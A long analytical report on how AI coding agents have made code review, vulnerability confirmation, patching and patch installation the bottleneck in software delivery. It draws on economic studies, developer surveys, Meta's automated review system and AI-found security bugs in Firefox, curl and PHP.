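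The method assumes that without agents, early and late adopters would have followed similar trends. If firms tended to buy agents just before a big push to ship more software, the estimates would be too high. Chen and Stratton argue that when a firm adopts agents depends largely on security checks, legal approval and trials, which take longer at some firms for reasons that probably have little to do with growth.

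The economists updated their estimates with newer data. Woodruff (2026) describes the November version in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), a page from the German podcast Software Architektur im Stream, gives the same sample of 720,542 developers at 655 firms. The August figures for review time and comments below come from an AI-written article in Pipeline Mag, *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026). Chen and Stratton's abstract confirms that both rose.

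| | August 2026 version | November 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Data end in | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved Jira issues | No significant change | +13.7%, borderline significant |
| Review time | +49% | +56.1% (submission to approval) |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

Resolved Jira issues are a rough measure of finished work, because an issue counts as resolved once its code is in use. Larger tasks could hide some growth in output, but a model's estimates of how long each task would take an engineer showed no sign that tasks had grown. In August, Chen and Stratton could rule out a rise of more than 12% in resolved issues. The November estimate is slightly above 12%. Newer agents may have begun to raise finished output, although the sample of firms also changed.

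Firms responded by shifting labor from writing code to reviewing it. According to Woodruff, the November version estimates that labor spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labor spent on review rose by 43.4%. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. If pull requests per developer rose by 36% and bug reports stayed level, reported bugs per pull request fell by about a quarter. Judged by bug reports, checking seems to have kept up with production at these firms, but only because people spent more hours on it.

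Woodruff had argued days earlier that most teams under this pressure approve code without really reading it, but he withdrew the claim after reading the study. He still cautions that firms paying for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most, and that a count of bug reports doesn't measure outages.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang's *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) found a similar pattern in public code and app stores. AI tools increased developers' coding activity by up to 180%, but increased the number of projects by only 50% and releases by 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* More new apps appeared in four major app stores, but total usage did not rise.

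Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. With that elasticity, equal weights and a fixed amount of human effort, the standard formula for combining two inputs implies that doubling AI effort raises output by 21%. Even unlimited AI effort raises it by no more than 26%. The equal weights are only an illustration, and human effort includes more than review, but the example shows how a fixed amount of human work can limit the gains from using AI to produce much more code.

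### More changes or worse drafts?

Reviews could be slower because there are more pull requests or because each one needs more fixes. If volume is the problem, firms need more reviewers, faster tools or fewer pull requests. If the code is poor, firms need better code generators, or authors who fix the code before submitting it.

The August data point mostly to repair. Pipeline Mag reports that the share of pull requests sent back for changes rose from 13% to 25%, while their size did not change significantly. If a firm had 100 pull requests before it adopted agents and 123 afterwards, reviewers would have sent back 13 before and about 31 after. At the old rate they would have sent back only 16 of the 123, so volume explains 3 of the 18 extra returns and the higher rate explains 15. The number that passed without requested changes would have risen only from 87 to 92.

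A higher rate of returns may reflect stricter reviewers rather than worse code. One junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that the engineer's company began requiring a senior engineer's approval for AI-written code after AI-generated commits caused outages. Only one person could approve changes on that engineer's project, and that person looked at the engineer's work about once a week, so better drafts would do little to shorten the wait.

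The rise in comments is also weaker evidence of poor drafts than it seems, because AI reviewers wrote some of the comments. Comments per pull request rose by about 35% after adoption. If AI tools wrote 23.3% of the later comments, the share that Pipeline Mag gives, then comments written by people rose by only about 4% per pull request. This estimate is rough because that share may not apply to the whole period.

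In the November version, the wait for a reviewer to start grew by 59.9%, and the review itself took 58.5% longer. The two causes affect each other, so these figures do not separate them. A reviewer repairing a bad draft starts the next one late, and one with a long queue takes longer to answer each revision.

Review labor grew faster than the number of pull requests, 43% against 36%, so the queue should have become shorter if each pull request had needed the same work as before. Either each one now needs more work, or the extra labor isn't available where the queue is. The second explanation has some support, since people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews, and a firm can't quickly hire more of them.

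Pipeline Mag concludes that adding an AI reviewer addresses the volume of code rather than its quality. But if the author runs the AI reviewer and fixes what it finds before asking for a human review, the quality of the code does improve.

### What reviewers report

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads, and collected 2,590 survey responses in July and August 2026. Of the respondents who could compare, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder since people began writing code with AI, and 22% said it had become easier.

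The survey suggests that drafts have become worse in some ways and better in others. The table shows how many respondents now see each problem more often and how many see it less often.

| Problem | More often | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The reviewer was less thorough than they wanted to be | 47% | 19% |
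| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| There was too little evidence of testing | 34% | 34% |
| The description lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |

The improvement in descriptions is consistent with AI writing one for every change. But a good description helps less if the author doesn't understand the code, because the author can't explain to the reviewer why it works as it does. One interviewee complained of coaching an author's AI agent through repeated failed revisions while the author only passed messages along.

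By this time AI review was almost universal at the company. Of the respondents, 82% had personally used AI to review code, and most of those did so at least half the time. Yet developers who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't.

AI review may still be useful despite this. Suppose one developer reviews 20 pull requests a week without AI, at half an hour each, which takes 10 hours. Another has 40, which would take 20 hours without AI but take 14 with it. The second developer spends four more hours reviewing than the first, even though AI saves six. Heavy review loads may lead people to adopt AI review. One interviewee said they built a reviewing agent for this reason, after realizing that reviews could fill eight hours a day.

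The comparison is also weak because developers who don't run AI reviews themselves still benefit from them. Automated reviewers comment on pull requests across the company, and 93% of respondents had seen these comments on changes they were reviewing. Only 1% had no experience of AI review.

In the survey, 78% of respondents said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster, though these are only impressions. Some of them may be relying on AI too much, since 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after using it. The survey is evidence against the claim that AI review has already solved the problem, because nearly everyone at this company had it and far more people found keeping up harder than found it easier.

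The most popular remedies shift work back to the code's authors. When respondents chose the most helpful changes to their team's practices, they most often picked expecting authors to review their own pull requests, with or without AI, before submitting them. Newman and colleagues recommend making an AI review compulsory at this stage. They caution that this may not free human reviewers to concentrate on design, because authors and reviewers see a code change differently.

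Heavy review loads may also reduce the future supply of reviewers. In the survey, 62% of respondents said their exchanges with authors felt less like chances to mentor, and 19% disagreed. Less mentoring would speed up the decline in expertise that Catalini, Hui and Wu predict.

### Meta's attempt to shorten the queue

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the amount of code in each change merged by a person at Meta grew by 105.9% in a year, and the number of changes per developer grew by 51%. If both figures cover the same changes, each developer produced about 3.1 times as much code. AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the growth in the number of changes. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

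Other evidence suggests that changes are getting larger. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, cites an analysis by the developer-analytics company DX in which the median pull request grew by 64%. But in their August version, Chen and Stratton found no significant growth in size. Their result may differ from Meta's because they compared adopters with firms that had not yet adopted agents, while Meta's figures compare one year with the next and so include every other cause of growth.

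Meta's response was RADAR, a system that can approve some changes without a human reviewer. A change must first satisfy fixed rules, which exclude open-source code and other sensitive areas. A model then predicts how likely the change is to cause an incident. Finally, an AI reviewer reads the code and approves it only if every part belongs to a safe category, such as removing unused code, and the reviewer's confidence is at least 8 out of 10. A person reviews changes that fail. If an AI agent wrote the change, there is also a delay before it merges, during which a person can still reject it.

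RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Engineers reversed these changes a third as often as other changes, and the changes caused serious production incidents at one-fiftieth of the usual rate. Changes that went through RADAR spent 35% less time waiting for and undergoing review than changes reviewed by people. Adams and colleagues also report that the total time until a change was closed fell by "over 330%", but a duration can't fall by more than 100%. Houck interprets the figure as 3.3 times faster, or about 70% less time.

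The low incident rate doesn't show that RADAR reviews code better than people do, because the system selects safe changes before it approves anything. Adams and colleagues describe a setting at which the risk model flags 10% of changes, including 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% of changes include the remaining 40%, so even before any reviewer reads the code, a flagged change is more than 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one.

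RADAR is the best-documented case in this report of automated review cutting delay at scale without an obvious rise in failures. When Meta relaxed the limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, the rates of reversals and incidents stayed low. But RADAR mostly relieves people of work that was easy to check, including routine cleanups generated by other AI systems. People still review the larger and riskier changes, and Adams and colleagues don't report whether those reviewers now respond faster.

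### What smaller firms say

For less exceptional companies, most evidence comes from surveys. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code reviews, so it has an interest in the finding that firms struggle with review. As Kerner (2026) reports in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Review cycles had slowed down since adopting AI for 38% of respondents and sped up for 25%.

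In the same survey, 47% of respondents said their organizations relied on coding agents to review the code those agents had written. Such reviews are especially prone to correlated errors.

Most firms still have people review AI-generated code. Of the respondents, 82% said developers manually review most or all of it before merging. But a manual review can be shallow. While 58% said they understood the code's intent but not every detail, 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. If the agent also wrote the tests, those 11% add very little independent checking.

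Newman and colleagues cite a mid-sized company that ordered its engineers to double their output with AI. The review load rose with output, and AI review largely replaced human review.

### Are firms just slow to adapt?

People who expect checking to keep pace can reply that these studies measure firms' habits, not what AI reviewers can do. Nearly 80% of the firms in Chen and Stratton's August data had used AI review tools by March 2026, according to Pipeline Mag, but the tools appeared on only 10.8% of pull requests. Use is growing quickly; Osmani notes that reviews by GitHub's Copilot grew tenfold in less than a year.

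The timing of the data supports this reply. Even in the November version, the data end in August 2026, only weeks after the release of Claude Opus 5, which was much better than earlier models at finding known bugs. Autonomous coding agents became widely available only in mid-2025, and Quartz (2026) points out that code written today may not ship for weeks or months. Some of the gap between code and finished software in Demirer and colleagues' study may therefore be a delay rather than a loss. The researchers expect AI to ease the human bottlenecks as it improves.

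Approval rules can also hide an improvement in the tools. Suppose a pull request waits eight hours for a reviewer, who then spends two hours on it. An AI assistant that halves the reviewer's work cuts the total only from ten hours to nine, unless the time saved also shortens the queue. If the firm let the AI approve the change alone, the eight-hour wait would disappear. CodeRabbit says most of its low-risk changes ship without human review. The company tracks how many defects come from each engineer. If an engineer merges risky work without requesting a review, a person checks their changes until their record improves.

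An approval rule is unnecessary only if the tools catch what the human reviewer would have caught, and the studies of firms don't show that they do. At least one firm in Chen and Stratton's interviews introduced its rule because AI-written code had caused outages. Quartz notes that each generation of coding tools has widened the gap between code written and software shipped. If adoption lag fully explains the gap, the gap should begin to narrow as firms adjust. The borderline rise in finished work in the November data might be an early sign of that narrowing.

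In a small trial, Jellyfish gave Cursor's Bugbot, an AI reviewer, to 18 of its own engineers and kept its human reviewers. The engineers then merged more than twice as many pull requests, reviewers requested 39% fewer changes, and there were 20% fewer bugs per developer. These figures suggest that an AI reviewer can improve drafts before people see them. But pull requests took longer to get through the whole process, which Jellyfish attributes to the same human reviewers having more of them to review.

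The trial is weak evidence about the size of the benefit. Jellyfish, which sells tools for measuring engineering work, tried to control for more productive engineers adopting AI sooner, but the trial covered only 18 people. These engineers also submitted much smaller pull requests than colleagues who didn't use Bugbot, and small changes are easier for anyone to review. Part of the increase therefore came from splitting work into more pieces.

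Woodruff reports two projections for 2031 from Chen and Stratton's model, which suggest how much firms could gain from faster review. If review continues at its current pace, software output rises by 57.8% and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding, output rises by 341.4%. These projections are not forecasts of what firms will do, but they give managers a strong reason to speed up approvals.

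Woodruff warns that a firm can reduce time to approval by making changes smaller and tests better, or by letting a model approve more of another model's work. A firm would have to track the defects that reach its users to learn whether its checks had become faster or merely weaker. Only 22% of respondents in the LeadDev survey said their organizations tracked these defects.

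## Security bugs: finding them, confirming them and fixing them

AI has improved checking most visibly in security. The developers of the Firefox browser fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025. In April 2026 they fixed 423, and AI had found about four fifths of them. But users are protected only once they install a fix, and the steps after finding a bug have not sped up as much as finding it.

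### From a suspicion to an installed fix

A *vulnerability* is a fault that an attacker could exploit, for example to read other people's data. Dealing with one takes four steps:

1. Someone suspects a flaw.
2. Someone confirms that it is real.
3. A developer writes a fix.
4. Users install the fix.

Confirming a security bug can take little work. Suppose a model identifies a possible bug in how a photo viewer handles certain damaged files. The model can create such a file and open it in the viewer. If the viewer crashes, the fault is real, however poor the model's reasoning was. No model has to judge the result, and anyone can repeat the test.

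Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that when its engineers had GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 read Firefox's code and list possible flaws, the models raised too many false alarms for the method to be practical. Mozilla's current system lets a model write and run a test for each suspected flaw, and dismisses those it can't reproduce.

Many vulnerabilities break a business rule without causing a crash. For example, a shop's website might let customers open each other's invoices. *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck*, by the security consultancy SRLabs, describes such rules as the riskiest gap. AI-written code often comes without a person's explanation of what it should do, and AI reviewers struggle to work that out. Mozilla rates the severity of bugs largely by crash symptoms, so its figures are more informative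 about memory errors than about broken rules.

### How many flaws AI has found

An early public test was the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, a research agency of the US Defense Department. Without human help, the competing systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in open-source programs and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and fixed 11 of them.

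In early 2026, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to send Mozilla 112 reports on Firefox in two weeks. The reports led to 22 CVEs (public records of vulnerabilities), according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Mozilla then used a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find 271 security bugs, and fixed them all in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

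CVE counts would not show this progress, because Mozilla grouped all the bugs that its own staff and tools had found for Firefox 150 under three CVEs.

The better model only partly explains the April peak, because Mozilla had also built a much better system around it. Some of the bugs were 15 or 20 years old, so part of the peak came from clearing a backlog. The count also doesn't measure the system's recall, the share of existing bugs it found. Outsiders reported another 41 of the bugs that Mozilla fixed that month.

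Firefox's developers kept up with the search for security bugs, but this took a lot of human work. More than 100 people contributed code, and others sorted reports, tested fixes and managed releases.

Mozilla's work was part of a wider effort. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partner organizations used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in a month. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic does not give the total number that the partners fixed.

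Anthropic publishes figures for each step of its own search of open-source software. The May figures below come from The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* (2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic's (2026) dashboard. "Maintainers" are the people, often volunteers, who look after an open-source project.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 | Growth |
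|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 | 1.6 times |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 3.4 times |
| Confirmed by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 | 3.5 times |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 3.2 times |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 | 6.5 times |

The number of patches grew fastest in percentage terms, but it started near zero. Between the two dates, the count of suspected flaws found by Claude models rose by 14,947, Anthropic sent 3,491 new reports, and maintainers patched 532 flaws. The number of reported flaws without a known patch nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. The November figures also include flaws found by other Claude models, so some of the growth may come from broader counting.

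Some of this lag is normal. Maintainers usually have 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes the details, and they sometimes don't announce the fix. But in May, Anthropic called the low number of patches a genuine problem. Serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down its reports.

A company can often fix its own code faster than an outsider can get a flaw fixed in an open-source project, because the outsider has to wait for the project's maintainers. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for businesses, Claude Opus 4.7 helped patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Palo Alto Networks, which makes security products, put more than five times as many patches as usual in one release. That is progress in fixing bugs, but it also gives customers more patches to install.

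### Real, but how serious?

94.2% of the suspected flaws that outside firms had reviewed by November were real. Yet Anthropic says human review limits how many it can report. After reproducing a flaw, the reviewer still has to judge how serious it is, check whether a fix already exists, and write a report that the maintainer can use.

The model is much less reliable at judging severity. By May, reviewers had examined 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They confirmed that 90.6% were real, but agreed that only 62.4% were that serious. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found a wider gap in September. Among published findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Judging severity requires knowing how people use the program and what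 an attacker could reach, whereas a test can show whether a flaw exists.

Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities. He also found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, while its detailed ledger marked only 202 as fixed. The ledger contained 247 withdrawn or duplicate findings, which made Garrity doubt the share of findings that Anthropic describes as real. At least 18 flaws had already been patched before Anthropic reported them.

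The security expert Bruce Schneier was also skeptical, objecting in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic asks people to trust figures without publishing the details. Anthropic's ledger partly addresses this by including a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, so outsiders can later check that the published details match. But a matching fingerprint doesn't show that the flaw was real or serious. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact than the number of confirmed flaws.

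SRLabs argues that a vulnerability count doesn't measure outcomes. Risk falls only when maintainers accept a report, then merge and release a fix, and users adopt the new version. Heavy reporting can also lead maintainers to do the wrong work. In OpenSC, a smart card library, someone proposed replacing a function partly because it attracted automated warnings. One observer saw this as an attempt to reduce the number of reports rather than the risk.

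SRLabs recommends that nobody start work on a finding until it comes with evidence that could prove it wrong. This evidence could be a small test that reproduces the flaw or an argument showing how untrusted data could reach the vulnerable code. Requiring it moves some of the work of confirming the flaw from the maintainer to whoever reported it.

### Bad reports, then too many good ones

Maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet with perhaps 30 billion installations, have faced both kinds of strain. In January 2026 the project stopped paying rewards for security reports because too many were worthless and the team had to investigate each one. It took an expert's time to refute a plausible report that anyone could have asked a model to write.

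The reports soon improved. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, dates the change to around March and calls the new situation "high quality chaos". By late May the project was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes. Stenberg was working longer hours than ever.

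The team's work did not shrink when the reports improved. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), daily.dev's summary of another Stenberg post, says about 15% to 16% of the reports described a confirmed vulnerability. Stenberg (2026) puts the share that described an ordinary bug at about 43%. If both rates held in a month with 30 reports, the team would receive about 5 vulnerabilities, 13 ordinary bugs and 12 reports that were neither. It could discard the last 12 after investigating them, but it would still have 18 faults to fix.

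One AI scan of curl shows how much a checker's apparent quality depends on what people count. Of its 45 findings, 5 were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs and 3 were not bugs. The remaining finding was completely wrong, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described. The scan's precision was 91% for bugs of any kind but 11% for vulnerabilities.

The difference also helps explain why Anthropic reports that 94.2% of reviewed findings are real while curl confirms a far smaller share. Anthropic's figure includes real flaws that the maintainers already know about or don't intend to fix. curl's rate covers reports from anyone, and its team has become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability.

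The team has continued to release fixes. In June, Stenberg reported in *Daniel's week* (2026) that the number of vulnerabilities waiting for the next release had risen from 13 to 18 in a week. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), he announced that the October release would fix 22 and come out a few weeks early because one of them was significant. The project has kept up by putting in more human hours, as the companies in the previous section did with code review.

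### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70% of websites run on the programming language PHP. In October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that could let an outsider run code on a web server. The flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, had been in the software for more than a decade.

According to Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, researchers had noticed the bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they did not seem exploitable. In 2026 the security firm Calif used AI to help produce a working demonstration, and the bugs became an emergency, although the code had not changed. AI had made it possible to confirm that the bugs were exploitable, which showed that the earlier judgment of their severity was wrong.

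*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Calif had found the first flaw in August with GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI funded. Researchers at Wiz, a security company owned by Google, found the flaws independently a few weeks later, using models from Google and OpenAI. OpenAI presented the discovery as evidence that AI lets defenders find flaws before attackers do. Calif was more cautious, noting that it had used only publicly available models and that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model.

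Attackers could therefore have used similar tools. Suppose defenders find a flaw first, and the fix takes 100 days to reach most users. If attackers need a year to find the same flaw, most users will be safe. If AI cuts that year to 40 days, users will be exposed for 60 days. When both sides find flaws faster, defenders benefit only if they also speed up the fix and its installation.

Attackers first tried to exploit the PHP flaws on October 17, four days before the fixes came out, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). They may have stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. Many organizations did not wait for the fixes. European and British cybersecurity agencies advised taking systems offline. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, among others, temporarily restricted access to their sites amid fears that attackers with AI would exploit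 the flaws before they could be fixed (Irei, 2026, *PHP2Shell postmortem*).

The damage was smaller than many had feared. On October 22, German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none of the millions of attempts had succeeded (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). Within a week, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls in four countries. There had still been no mass attacks.

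Whittaker says so little happened because months of private work got fixes to the largest web hosts before the public announcement, and because the flaws were difficult to exploit. Since the precautions may have helped, it is hard to tell whether they were excessive. Millions of sites and servers remained unpatched at the end of October, so the fourth step was far from complete.

There were also too few people to carry out the later steps. The PHP Foundation, which supports the PHP programming language, told Reuters that bug reports were increasing while the number of contributors stayed about the same. In May, it had received a grant for a security team. Anthropic says in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it will gradually shift its support from finding vulnerabilities to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

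Developers can also need fewer fixes if they eliminate a whole class of flaws at once. In logs reviewed by Mozilla, models repeatedly tried one way of breaking Firefox's defenses and failed, because Mozilla's engineers had earlier changed the design instead of fixing such flaws one by one. Proofs that code cannot crash similarly protect the programs they cover.

### New flaws in AI-written code

Most of these bugs were in code people wrote years ago. Whether software becomes safer overall also depends on how many flaws AI adds. Veracode, a company that sells security testing, measures how often AI-written code avoids a particular kind of flaw. *AI-Assisted Coding* (flamehaven, 2026) reports that the average pass rate was about 55% in an earlier Veracode report and 56% in the 2026 one, which tested more than 100 models.

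Veracode has a commercial interest in finding insecure code. It also chose tasks where security matters, so the result doesn't mean that 44% of all AI-written code is insecure. The average includes many models that developers may rarely use, and the best model passed 68% of the time. Models that reason before answering did somewhat better than others, but larger models did little better than small ones. Almost all the code was syntactically correct, so flaws were hard to notice from its appearance.

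If the pass rate stays flat, flaws grow almost as fast as the volume of code. Suppose a team completes 100 security-sensitive tasks at a pass rate of 55%, and its checker catches 60% of the flaws. The code has 45 flaws, and 18 of them escape. If the team doubles its output at a pass rate of 56%, the code has 88 flaws. The checker's recall then has to rise to about 80% to keep the number of escapes at 18. Even then, developers have 70 flaws to fix instead of 27.

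Recent progress in finding flaws suggests that such a rise in recall is possible, at least for flaws that a test can confirm. Mozilla plans to run its system on each change as developers add it to Firefox. Developers still have to fix a flaw caught before release, but users don't have to install the fix.
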